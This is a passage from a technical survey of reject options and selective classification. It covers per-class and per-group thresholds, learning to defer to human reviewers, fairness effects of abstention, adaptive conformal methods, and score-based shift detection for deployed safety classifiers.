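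The ensemble had better ordering than the single network but less accurate probabilities. Expected calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.034 for the ensemble and 0.025 for the single network after scaling. Albzour and Lam suggest that averaging two networks pulls confidence towards the middle of the scale, which hurts calibration but also lowers confidence in errors that only one network makes with high confidence. An operator who sets the threshold by sweeping labelled data would benefit from the ensemble's ordering, while one who sets it directly from Chow's rule would need to correct the ensemble's probabilities first.

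Calibrating groups of cases separately can change the curve even if it keeps the order within each group. If one group's scores are too high, lowering them moves its cases below some from other groups in the combined list.

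## When should the threshold differ between classes, groups or inputs?

If the scores are true probabilities and neither the harm of an error nor the harm of a rejection varies between inputs, varying the threshold can only worsen the overall trade-off between errors and rejections. Suppose a classifier makes predictions for one group of patients when it is at least 80% likely to be right, but requires 90% for another group. It would accept predictions that are 81% likely to be right in the first group and reject predictions that are 89% likely to be right in the second.

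A varying threshold can help when one of these assumptions fails. The probabilities may be wrong by different amounts for different classes, groups or inputs. Some errors may also be worse than others. In the earlier filter example, a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the filter needed 95% confidence to label a case "safe" but only 50% to label it "harmful". An operator may also have to meet a separate requirement for each group, such as a cap on the error rate for men and for women, and may accept a worse overall trade-off to do so.

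### When the same score means different things

Suppose a classifier gives one of four scores to each case, and each score is more reliable in group A than in group B:

| Score | Predictions that are right, group A | Predictions that are right, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 55% |

If each group has 100 cases at each score, a shared threshold of 0.8 accepts 200 cases from each. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 for group A and raising it to 0.9 for group B keeps the total at 400 but removes more than a third of the errors:

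| Thresholds | Accepted, A and B | Errors, A and B | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for both | 200 and 200 | 6 and 35 | 10.3% |
| 0.7 for A, 0.9 for B | 300 and 100 | 16 and 10 | 6.5% |

The two thresholds compensate for inaccurate scores. The designer could get the same result with a single threshold by replacing each score with the accuracy observed for that score and group, then accepting every prediction at 90% or above.

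The correction also raises coverage to 75% in group A and lowers it to 25% in group B. An operator who had to give both groups 50% coverage would need to return to the shared threshold and accept 15 more errors.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, by Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated class probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each predicted class. If the estimates are too high for one class and too low for another, a single cut-off accepts too many predictions of the first class and too few of the second. Class thresholds can adjust each cut-off separately, but they cannot correct errors that vary within a class. Fumera and colleagues reported that class thresholds performed better than a single threshold in classifying remote-sensing images taken with several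 sensors.

In *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, Dalitz (2009) chose the class thresholds that gave the highest accuracy among accepted cases while keeping the reject rate below a cap. Without the cap, a classifier could raise this accuracy by rejecting almost everything. A single threshold is the case where all class thresholds are equal, so the best set of class thresholds can never do worse than the best single threshold on the data used to choose them. It can do worse on new data, because several thresholds can fit chance patterns more closely than one.

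Class thresholds have a practical advantage over group thresholds because the predicted class is always known when the threshold is applied. A person's group may be unrecorded, or the law may forbid using it.

### Choosing many thresholds together

Testing every combination of thresholds quickly becomes impractical. With ten classes and 100 candidate thresholds for each, there are 100<sup>10</sup> combinations. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2018) describes a method for choosing the best combination without trying them all.

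Their classifiers store one or more typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and give each input the class of the nearest prototype. This divides the inputs into cells, one around each prototype, and each cell gets its own threshold. For two of the three classifiers, the confidence score is

(*d*<sup>−</sup> − *d*<sup>+</sup>) ÷ (*d*<sup>−</sup> + *d*<sup>+</sup>),

where *d*<sup>+</sup> is the distance to the nearest prototype and *d*<sup>−</sup> is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The score is close to 0 at a boundary between classes and close to 1 near a prototype.

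Within a cell, the designer sorts labelled cases by score. Raising the threshold past a wrong prediction removes an error at no loss, so the only thresholds worth considering are those that stop just before a correct prediction. Each cell can then be summarised by how many errors it rejects for each number of correct predictions given up. Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with three cells:

| Correct predictions rejected in the cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
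|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rejected, cell 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Errors rejected, cell 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | – |
| Errors rejected, cell 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Giving up one correct prediction in each cell rejects 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 errors. Giving up three correct predictions in the last cell and none elsewhere rejects 3 + 2 + 20 = 25 errors.

The exact method is dynamic programming, which builds the answer one cell at a time. Let *E*<sub>*j*</sub>(*i*) be the errors rejected in cell *j* when it gives up *i* correct predictions, and let *B*(*n*, *j*) be the most errors that the first *j* cells can reject while giving up *n* in total. Then

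*B*(*n*, *j*) = largest value over *i* of [*B*(*n* − *i*, *j* − 1) + *E*<sub>*j*</sub>(*i*)].

Adding a cell reuses the best results for the previous cells, so the computation grows with the square of the number of cases instead of exponentially with the number of cells. The final column of results gives the whole curve of operating points.

At each step, a faster, greedy method gives up correct predictions in the cell where doing so rejects the most additional errors. It also checks whether putting all the rejections in one cell would be better. The method can still miss the best combination. In the example, it rejects 30 errors by giving up six correct predictions, but giving up three in cell 1 and three in cell 3 would have rejected 31. On real data, Fischer and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods, except on two small datasets at high reject rates.

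One study compared local thresholds with a single global one on held-out data. It used one prototype per class, so each local threshold was also a class threshold. Two of the classifiers measured distance the same way everywhere, and a more flexible one learned a separate distance measure for each prototype's cell.

| Data | Effect of local thresholds |
|---|---|
| Two overlapping clusters (artificial) | Almost none, for all three classifiers |
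| Five clusters with very different spreads (artificial) | Large gain for the two simpler classifiers, none needed for the flexible one |
| 2,310 patches of outdoor images | Clear gain for the two simpler classifiers |
| 1,440 images of 20 objects | Clear gain for the weakest classifier |
| 215 meat samples | Slight gain for one simpler classifier, whose accuracy rose from about 92% to 94% when it rejected 10% |
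| 147 patients with adrenal tumours | Almost none up to a 10% reject rate, some gain beyond it |

Fischer and colleagues designed the five-cluster data to favour local thresholds, so they show only that a large gain is possible. The results for the flexible classifier are more informative. On the same data, it matched the theoretical best with either kind of threshold, because its distance measure had already adjusted the scores to each cluster. On the object images, it reached 100% accuracy by rejecting less than 2% of cases, so local thresholds had little room to improve on it. The tumour result is weak evidence for a gain at high reject rates, because the 1,000 random splits it averages over all reuse the same 147 patients.

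Hendrickx and colleagues note that designers can calibrate the score to be consistent across classes, groups and inputs instead of setting local thresholds. Where possible, this is usually the better choice, because the designer can then change the operating point by adjusting a single threshold, whereas local thresholds have to be chosen again for each new operating point.

### When a person takes over

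Chow's rule assigns a constant loss *d* to every rejection. If a person decides the rejected cases, the loss includes that person's mistakes, which are more common on some cases than on others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls the resulting problem learning to defer and proves that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every input.

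A model that detects melanoma may perform poorly on a form that lacks the usual dark pigment. If it defers based only on its own confidence, it will pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for the case in which all mistakes cost the same and consulting the expert is free. The model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best prediction. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a more general cost, which adds a fee *β* for each consultation and multiplies the expert's mistakes by a weight *α*. With *m*(*x*) for the model's chance of error, as before, and *e*(*x*) for the expert's, the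 model should defer when

*m*(*x*) > *α* *e*(*x*) + *β*.

The right side is a threshold that varies with the input. Suppose *α* is 1 and there is no fee. On one image, the model has a 35% chance of error and the doctor 45%, so the model should predict. On another image, the model has a 10% chance of error and the doctor 2%, so the model should defer. A fixed threshold of 20% would get both decisions wrong. If the fee were a tenth of the loss from a mistake, the model should predict on both images.

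To use this rule, a designer needs records of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers. One approach is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and defer when the second model is more confident. Mozannar and Sontag instead trained a single network with one output for each class and an extra output for deferring. Its loss is

−log *q*<sub>*y*</sub> − [expert is right] × log *q*<sub>defer</sub>,

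where the outputs *q* add up to 1, *y* is the true class, and the bracket is 1 if the expert is right and 0 otherwise. The function with the lowest expected loss has outputs in proportion to the true class probabilities and to the expert's chance of being right. If the two classes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right 60% of the time, dividing by their total of 1.6 gives outputs of 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38. The largest belongs to the first class, so the network predicts it. Choosing the largest output is therefore the same as applying the best rule.

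Training the parts together also lets a classifier with limited capacity focus on cases the expert gets wrong. In one test, the expert was perfect on five of ten classes of photographs and guessed on the rest. With only 2,000 training images, joint training gave a combined accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for two separate models.

Mozannar and Sontag also used real human labels for the same kind of photographs to simulate an average person, who was right 95.2% of the time.

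| Method | Decided by the model | Model's accuracy on those | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate models | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Joint training | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

Joint training was more accurate than using two separate models, but it sent the person more than twice as many images, or about 23 extra consultations for each mistake avoided. If a consultation costs more than about 4% as much as a mistake, the separate models have the lower total cost. However, neither method was trained with a consultation cost, and a jointly trained model that accounted for one would presumably have deferred less often.

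Madras and colleagues tested what happens when the human reviewer is less accurate for some groups than for others. They predicted which criminal defendants would reoffend, and simulated the reviewer with a second classifier that had extra information. They then reversed 30% of the reviewer's decisions on younger defendants, which made the reviewer less accurate overall than the model. The model that had learned to defer sent the reviewer more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and its best settings beat both the model alone and the reviewer alone. Two cut-offs on the model's risk score could not have done this, because the score does not show which defendants the reviewer tends to misjudge.

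These experiments simulated reviewers with fixed error rates. A real reviewer's accuracy may change with fatigue, with workload, or because the model now sends only hard cases, and the estimate of *e*(*x*) would then be out of date.

### Training a rejector for one coverage

Often there is no record of how well a person handles the rejected cases. A designer can then still let a network learn which inputs to reject, if someone sets the share it must answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, built a network with one output layer for predicting and another that scores each input for acceptance. Its main loss is

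selective loss + 32 × max(0, *c* − coverage)²,

where *c* is the target coverage. The penalty applies only when the network accepts too few inputs. A third output layer, used only in training, learns to classify every image, because the network could otherwise settle on an easy part of the training data before it had learned useful features.

SelectiveNet thus compares inputs with one another to fill a quota. It takes no account of what happens to the rejected inputs, so the same images would go to an excellent reviewer and to a poor one. It is also tied to a coverage, although the designer can adjust the cut-off on the acceptance score afterwards with unlabelled data. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the effect of doing so on small photographs in ten classes. Each cell shows selective risk:

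| Coverage in use | Ordinary network, threshold on top probability | SelectiveNet trained for 70% | Trained for 80% | Trained for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.34% | 0.51% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.88% | 0.86% | 0.79% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.65% | 2.40% | 2.43% |

At 90% coverage, the network trained for that target made about 219 errors on 9,000 accepted images, compared with 260 for the ordinary network. On photographs of house numbers, the training brought no gain at 95% coverage. Training for the exact coverage mattered less than expected from the design, since the network trained for 90% had the lowest risk at 80%. A larger change of target was more harmful, as the same network did no better than an ordinary threshold at 70% and may have done worse. All the figures are averages of only three runs.

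### When each group has its own requirement

Even with perfect probabilities, capping each group's selective risk can require different thresholds. Suppose error probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 in one group and from 0.04 to 0.5 in another group of the same size. With a 5% cap on each group, the first group's threshold is 10%, as in the earlier example. The second group's threshold is only 6%, because it has no cases below 4% to offset harder ones. Total coverage is 12.2%. A single threshold of 8.5% would raise total coverage to 13.5% and keep the combined selective risk at 5%, but selective risk would be 4.3% in the first group and 6.3% in the second. Meeting the cap in both groups therefore reduces total coverage by 1.3 points.

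Without such a requirement, rejecting more cases can widen the gap between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets where a misleading clue usually matches the right answer. In one, networks learned to detect fluid around the lungs from X-rays. Many patients with this condition have already been treated with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

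Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less, and on three datasets its accuracy sometimes fell. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. In classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, raising the threshold lowered accuracy on the worst group, typically blond men, who made up under 1% of the training images.

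Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the confidence score when a prediction is right and minus the confidence score when it is wrong. A threshold *τ* removes every case with a margin between −*τ* and *τ*. Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1.5 in a large group and at −0.5 in a small one:

| | Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy at *τ* = 1 | Coverage at *τ* = 1 |
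|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| Small group | 31% | 18% | 38% |

In the small group, the threshold removes a larger share of the correct predictions than of the wrong ones. If this group makes up 5% of cases, overall accuracy still rises from 90% to 97%, so an operator who looked only at the average would think the threshold was working well. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions including the bell curve, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%.

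Separate thresholds for each group can fix only part of this problem. They can equalise coverage between groups, and can hold every group to the same error rate if higher scores mean more reliable predictions within each one. In the small group above, higher scores mean less reliable predictions, so no threshold gets the error rate below 69%. The operator would have to decline to predict for the whole group or find a better score.

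The groups in these datasets are also defined by both the misleading clue and the true answer, such as patients who have fluid around the lungs but no chest tube. A designer can't set a threshold for such a group, because the true answer is unknown when the classifier makes its prediction. The designer could set one threshold for everyone without a chest tube, but it would be the same for patients with and without the condition.

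Jones and colleagues instead trained the network to minimise its loss on the worst group rather than its average loss. Accuracy became more similar across groups, and the worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell. This method needs group labels for training but not for prediction. It is a better remedy than group thresholds when a misleading clue causes the gap between groups, because it changes which predictions the network is confident about.

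### Fairness after the case is handed over

A system can still be unfair when it passes cases to a fair reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier for hate speech and offensive language on 24,783 tweets, with a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. Harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged more often than other harmless tweets, by 23 percentage points for the classifier alone, 3 for the reviewer alone, and 45 when the classifier deferred by comparing confidence scores.

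Sending low-confidence predictions to a reviewer can widen the gap in error rates between groups if the classifier's mistakes have low confidence scores in one group and high scores in the other. For instance, a classifier might wrongly flag 55% of harmless tweets in one dialect and 32% in another. If the reviewer corrects most of the mistakes in the second dialect but sees few of those in the first, the rates could fall to 52% and 7%. Both groups would be better off, but the gap would nearly double, from 23 to 45 percentage points. Mozannar and Sontag's joint training did not reduce the gap between dialects by much either.

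A designer can choose thresholds using a loss that penalises unequal error rates between groups. Madras and colleagues gave each group its own pair of thresholds and searched 1,000 random combinations for the one with the lowest total loss from errors, deferrals and unequal error rates. When deferred cases went to a simulated reviewer who was more accurate than the model but not trained to be fair, taking the reviewer's decisions into account gave a better trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates than applying the same penalty to every deferral.

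Later work pays more attention to who loses access to a prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines systems that hide uncertain predictions from the decision-maker. It warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can add to existing disadvantages. But abstaining is sometimes necessary for fairness. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier forced to decide every case cannot always meet certain fairness criteria, such as equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups.

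Small groups make it hard to set thresholds and check fairness. Suppose a group has 40 accepted cases and a true error rate of 5%. The observed error rate has a 13% chance of being zero and a 14% chance of being 10% or more. A designer who sets a threshold from these cases may be responding to noise, and certificates for many groups need far more labels. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group, and identifies group sizes at which the data cannot show whether a disparity exists.

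*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction for a subgroup. If a subgroup is merely small, the method relies on the broader groups that contain it, so it doesn't decline to predict for people just because few others in the data resemble them. This works only if the subgroup resembles the broader group, which blond men in the celebrity photographs did not.

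## Can a threshold that changes over time cope with changing data?

An adaptive threshold can keep the error rate near its target while the data change, but only on average over many cases, and only if someone keeps supplying correct answers. Without those answers, an operator can detect some changes and switch to a stricter threshold, but cannot measure the new error rate.

### How a fixed threshold fails without warning

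Data can change in several ways. The mix of inputs can shift, as when a filter built for English starts to receive Bangla. One class can also become more common. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, for example when a harmless word becomes slang for a drug.

Suppose a classifier has a selective risk of 5%, and a new kind of input starts to make up 10% of the cases it accepts. If the classifier gets half of these new inputs wrong with its usual confidence, selective risk rises to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. Coverage and the distribution of confidence scores stay the same, so an operator without labels sees no sign that the error rate has nearly doubled.

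*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives the example of a safety classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. Labels for a deployed classifier rarely arrive in real time, so a periodic check might not detect the drop for days or weeks.

Some shifts do change coverage. In the earlier example with three groups of inputs, coverage fell as selective risk rose. A fall in coverage is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the error rate has risen, or by how much.

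### Following the scores

The easiest way to move a threshold uses only the scores. For example, a filter can always block the riskiest 1% of recent requests, whatever their scores are. Out of 10,000 requests, it blocks 100. If the number of harmful requests rises from 100 to 1,000, at least 900 of them pass, even if the filter ranks every harmful request above every harmless one.

The table compares this quota, with a perfect ranking, to a fixed cut-off that catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of harmless ones:

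| Harmful requests in 10,000 | Quota: harmful passed | Quota: harmless blocked | Fixed cut-off: harmful passed | Fixed cut-off: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 1 | 500 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 450 |

The quota works best when exactly 1% of requests are harmful. During an attack, many requests have high scores but only the highest 100 can be blocked, so the cut-off rises just when more requests need blocking. Rescaling each score against last week's traffic can have the same effect.

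Moving the threshold with the scores makes sense when the scores have changed but the requests have not, such as after a model update that puts the scores on a new scale. The operator can run both models on the same old requests and choose a threshold for the new model that blocks the same share as the old one did. But the operator can't tell from the scores alone whether they rose because the model changed or because more people are making harmful requests.

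### Following the errors

The alternative is to move the threshold when the classifier turns out to be right or wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a rule of this kind for data streams, which they credit to Krawczyk and Cano and to later work by Boulegane and colleagues. If the threshold *τ* is the lowest confidence that the classifier accepts, the rule is:

- after a correct prediction, lower *τ* slightly, so the classifier accepts more;
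- after a wrong prediction, raise *τ*, so it accepts less.

Hendrickx and colleagues give the opposite signs, so the threshold rises after a correct prediction. This conflicts with their survey's definition of *τ* as a minimum confidence, because an accurate classifier would then abstain more and more. The signs would fit a threshold on uncertainty, where the classifier accepts cases below the cut-off.

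The sizes of the two steps determine where the threshold settles. If a correct prediction lowers it by *a* and an error raises it by *b*, the movements balance when

error rate among accepted cases = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If an error raised the threshold only as far as a correct prediction lowered it, the threshold would fall until half of the accepted predictions were wrong, or until the classifier accepted everything. For a target error rate of 5% among accepted predictions, an error must raise the threshold 19 times as far as a correct prediction lowers it.

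### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same idea to conformal prediction and prove a long-run bound that holds for any sequence of data. On unchanging data, setting the method's level to *ε* gives sets that leave out the true class at about that rate. On changing data, the level that gives this error rate also changes, so the method adjusts it after every case:

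*ε*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γ*(*ε* − *e*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Here *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> is the level used for case *t*, *γ* is the step size, and *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the set left out the true class and 0 otherwise. A lower level gives larger sets. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each error lowers the level by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001.

The level cannot run far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every class, so it can't be wrong and the level rises again. Above 1, the set is empty, so it is always wrong and the level falls. The sum of all the steps is therefore limited, and after *T* cases

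|error rate of the sets − *ε*| ≤ (max(*ε*<sub>1</sub>, 1 − *ε*<sub>1</sub>) + *γ*) ÷ (*Tγ*).

With a starting level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the right side is 0.91 ÷ 10 = 0.091 after 1,000 cases, so the error rate is certain to be within 9.1 percentage points of the 10% target. After 10,000 cases, it is certain to be within 0.91 points.

Most of this 9.1-point slack allows for sets that are larger than they need to be. The level starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.01, so after 1,000 cases the error rate can exceed the target by at most (0.1 + 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.011, or 1.1 points.

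A larger step size tightens the bound and lets the method react faster, but it makes the level vary more, and the prediction sets alternate between very large and very small. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, which doubles the bound. Their theory suggests larger steps when the best level changes quickly.

They tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, with a target error rate of 10%. The comparison method recalculated its cut-off every day from the last 1,250 trading days but kept its level fixed at 0.1. They selected four of twelve stocks because this method clearly failed on them. Its error rate on those four, measured over roughly two years at a time, strayed far from 10%, notably for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's error rate stayed within the variation expected by chance on the same four, and they report that the method did well on all twelve. Regular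 recalibration on past data may therefore be too slow when conditions change abruptly.

Volatility also suits the method unusually well, because the true value is known the day after each prediction. The bound limits only the average error rate over the whole stream, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. A method that repeatedly gave the full set of classes nine times and then an empty set would meet a 10% target exactly without using the input.

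### Errors among accepted cases

The long-run bound doesn't limit selective risk. Suppose two classes are equally likely, the scores carry no information about the class, and the classifier accepts an input only when the set contains one class. With a 10% error target, the method can settle into giving both classes in 80% of its sets and one class in the other 20%. Half of the single-class sets are wrong, so the error rate across all inputs is 10%, which meets the target, but the selective risk is 50%.

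The method also makes the classifier abstain too little when inputs become harder. Sets with both classes are never wrong, so the level keeps rising and the sets keep shrinking until enough of them are wrong. The classifier should abstain more on harder inputs, but it has to keep making predictions to reach the target error rate.

To control selective risk, an operator can apply the same update to the accepted cases alone. Write *λ* for the cap on selective risk. After each accepted case, the threshold rises by *γ*(1 − *λ*) if the prediction was wrong and falls by *γλ* if it was right, but never below 0. Since no confidence score exceeds 1, the threshold can't rise much above 1, and after *N* accepted cases

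selective risk ≤ *λ* + (1 + *γ*(1 − *λ*) − *τ*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*γN*),

where *τ*<sub>1</sub> is the starting threshold. With a 5% cap, a step size of 0.01 and a starting threshold of 0.8, selective risk is at most 7.1% after 1,000 accepted cases and 5.2% after 10,000, whatever the data.

This rule can get stuck. If a run of errors pushes the threshold above every score, the classifier accepts nothing and receives no further feedback, so the threshold stays where it is even after the data return to normal. The operator can avoid this by having someone label a few rejected cases.

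### Late and partial feedback

Any rule that learns from errors works less well when labels arrive late. A service with 10,000 requests a day and labels that arrive a week late makes 70,000 decisions before the first correction. The threshold also keeps adjusting to old errors for a week after their cause has gone. With the settings above and a delay of 1,000 cases, adaptive conformal inference has labels for 9,000 of the first 10,000 cases. The error rate among those 9,000 could exceed the target by as much as about 10 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 without the delay.

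Labels may also arrive for only some cases. The user of a chatbot can give a thumbs-down to a wrong answer, but if the chatbot declines to answer, nobody learns whether its answer would have been right. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, designed a method for this situation, called ExAUL. It keeps a weight for each of 1,000 thresholds between 0 and 1 and works in rounds:

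1. Draw a threshold at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Answer if the confidence score reaches the threshold, and otherwise reply "I don't know".
3. Collect the user's feedback on that response.
4. Work out the loss of every threshold that would have led to the same response.
5. Reduce the weights of the thresholds with high losses.

The fourth step makes the method practical by letting the learner update many thresholds at once. If an answer has a score of 0.7 and the threshold drawn was 0.5, every threshold up to 0.7 would have produced the same answer, so one thumbs-down counts against all of them. If the threshold drawn was 0.8, the learner knows that every threshold above 0.7 would have abstained. The method divides each loss by the probability of observing it, so that thresholds whose losses are seldom observed are not underweighted. Without this shared feedback,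 the theoretical bound on the extra loss from learning would be about √1,000, or 32, times as large.

A correct answer has a loss of 0, a mistake has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of *λ* + 1/√*T*, where *λ* is the cap on selective risk and *T* is the planned number of questions. With a 10% cap and 30,000 questions, the loss for abstaining is 0.106. This is the constant loss for abstaining in Chow's rule, set just above the cap. The guarantee follows from comparing the learner with the strictest threshold, which always abstains. If the learner's total loss is not much higher than that threshold's, its selective risk cannot be far above the cap.

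The formula still allows selective risk to be well above the cap. For 30,000 questions, 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence, it allows an excess of 7.5 percentage points if the model answers every question, and 14.4 points if it answers half. An operator with a 10% cap and 50% coverage is therefore guaranteed only that selective risk will stay below about 24%.

The measured results are better than that. Lee and colleagues used two sets of trivia and search questions, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. When the stream switched from the first to the second, ExAUL kept selective risk under control at a 10% cap, while the version without shared feedback had a sharp rise in errors. They also varied the share of harder questions in streams of 60,000:

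| Selective risk, 10% cap | 20% harder | 40% harder | 60% harder | 80% harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, questions mixed throughout | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4, harder questions last | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions mixed throughout | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harder questions last | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

Selective risk was about 16–21% on the harder questions and 5–7% on the easier ones, and neither figure changed much with the mix of questions. So the overall rate met the cap mainly when there were enough easy questions to offset the hard ones. A learner that fully adapted would have become stricter as the share of hard questions grew. These results are within the guarantee, which even after 60,000 questions allows the rate to exceed the cap by about 5 percentage points at full coverage. But they show how slowly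 the method adapts.

In another test, a second language model chose questions to make ExAUL fail. At first it chose only hard questions, which led ExAUL to abstain more and reduced errors. The second model then mixed in questions on which the answering model was confidently wrong or needlessly doubtful, but selective risk still stayed under its 20% cap. In a simulated conversation about a series of passages, with a 10% cap, selective risk fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without abstention.

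The feedback in these experiments came from a small language model. It agreed with human judgements on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers, so its own error rate was close to the 10% cap. The method controls the rate of thumbs-down, which equals the true error rate only if users judge correctly. Users who approve bad answers, by mistake or on purpose, would lower the threshold.

To learn how often its doubtful answers are correct, a classifier also has to give some of them. This may be acceptable for trivia, but a safety filter would have to let through requests that it flags as possibly harmful. Sending a random sample of blocked requests to a reviewer gives the same information without that risk.

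### Recertifying the threshold after a shift

If data change in distinct steps, for example when a new product launches, an operator can collect labels after each change and certify a new threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a support ticket. A small statistical model computes a risk score from signs of uncertainty in the language model's output, and each known type of data, or regime, has its own threshold on that score.

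The procedure measures how far each new input is from examples of the known regimes. If the input is close enough to the nearest regime, the procedure uses that regime's threshold. If the input is too far away, or after an alarm about the stream as a whole, it uses the stricter of two thresholds certified on different kinds of data. When a labelled batch from a new regime arrives, it sets a threshold for that regime with Learn-then-Test, the fixed-order procedure described earlier.

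With a 10% cap and 90% confidence, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted cases to pass. The certificate is valid only while the new regime lasts. Each certificate has up to a 10% chance of being false, so an operator who certifies ten regimes may find that one threshold misses its target.

Saeed and colleagues tested three small language models on data with new subjects, different class frequencies, requests that fitted no option, and altered lists of options. They counted how often the error rate among answered cases exceeded 10%:

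| Method | Tests above the 10% target, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 3–5 |
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 5–15 |
| Conformal sets, answering only when the set has one option | 9–14 |

A certificate with 90% confidence could fail in about 3 of 27 tests even on unchanged data, so the best method did nearly as well as if the data hadn't shifted. However, no certificate covers a shift before labels for the shifted data arrive, and the same method could do worse on other shifts. The conformal sets were ordinary, not adaptive, but the guarantee for adaptive sets doesn't limit selective risk either.

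Choosing a threshold by distance from known regimes made little difference. The quality of the risk score and the choice of calibration data mattered more. Operators therefore have reason to improve the score and collect more varied labels before building a system that switches between thresholds.

### Detecting a shift without labels

Both the stricter threshold and the new labels depend on someone noticing the shift. Leong tested how quickly a monitor that uses only scores can detect a shift for four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from normal traffic. For any given value, the share of scores below it may differ between the two sets, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest such difference. The monitor raises an alarm when this statistic is larger than nearly all those found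 in simulations without a shift.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, prompts in Singlish or known jailbreaks. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. The monitor detected the shift in 694 of 800 tests (86.8%). With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift. This delay varied widely, from about 24 prompts for one classifier on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

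The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 shifted streams. The 106 failures were false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream. But these shifts were easy to detect, because the traffic changed at once from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. The 86.8% success rate is for detecting a constructed change in scores, and doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a loss of accuracy.

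Smaller changes are much harder to detect. In a simulation for one classifier, the KS monitor reached 80% detection only when shifted prompts made up at least 20% of the traffic. The attack in the quota example, where harmful requests rise from 1% to 10%, would probably go unnoticed for a long time. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected shifts as small as 4% after about 930 prompts. Its reliability in practice is unclear, because on mixed harmless traffic it raised false alarms in nearly every stream in one run and in only 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong could not explain the difference.

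The KS monitor also performed poorly on mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from five sources, including code and creative writing, instead of one. Recalibrating the alarm on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong measured this on only one classifier, but the result probably applies to others, because the monitor responds to any change in scores, harmful or not.

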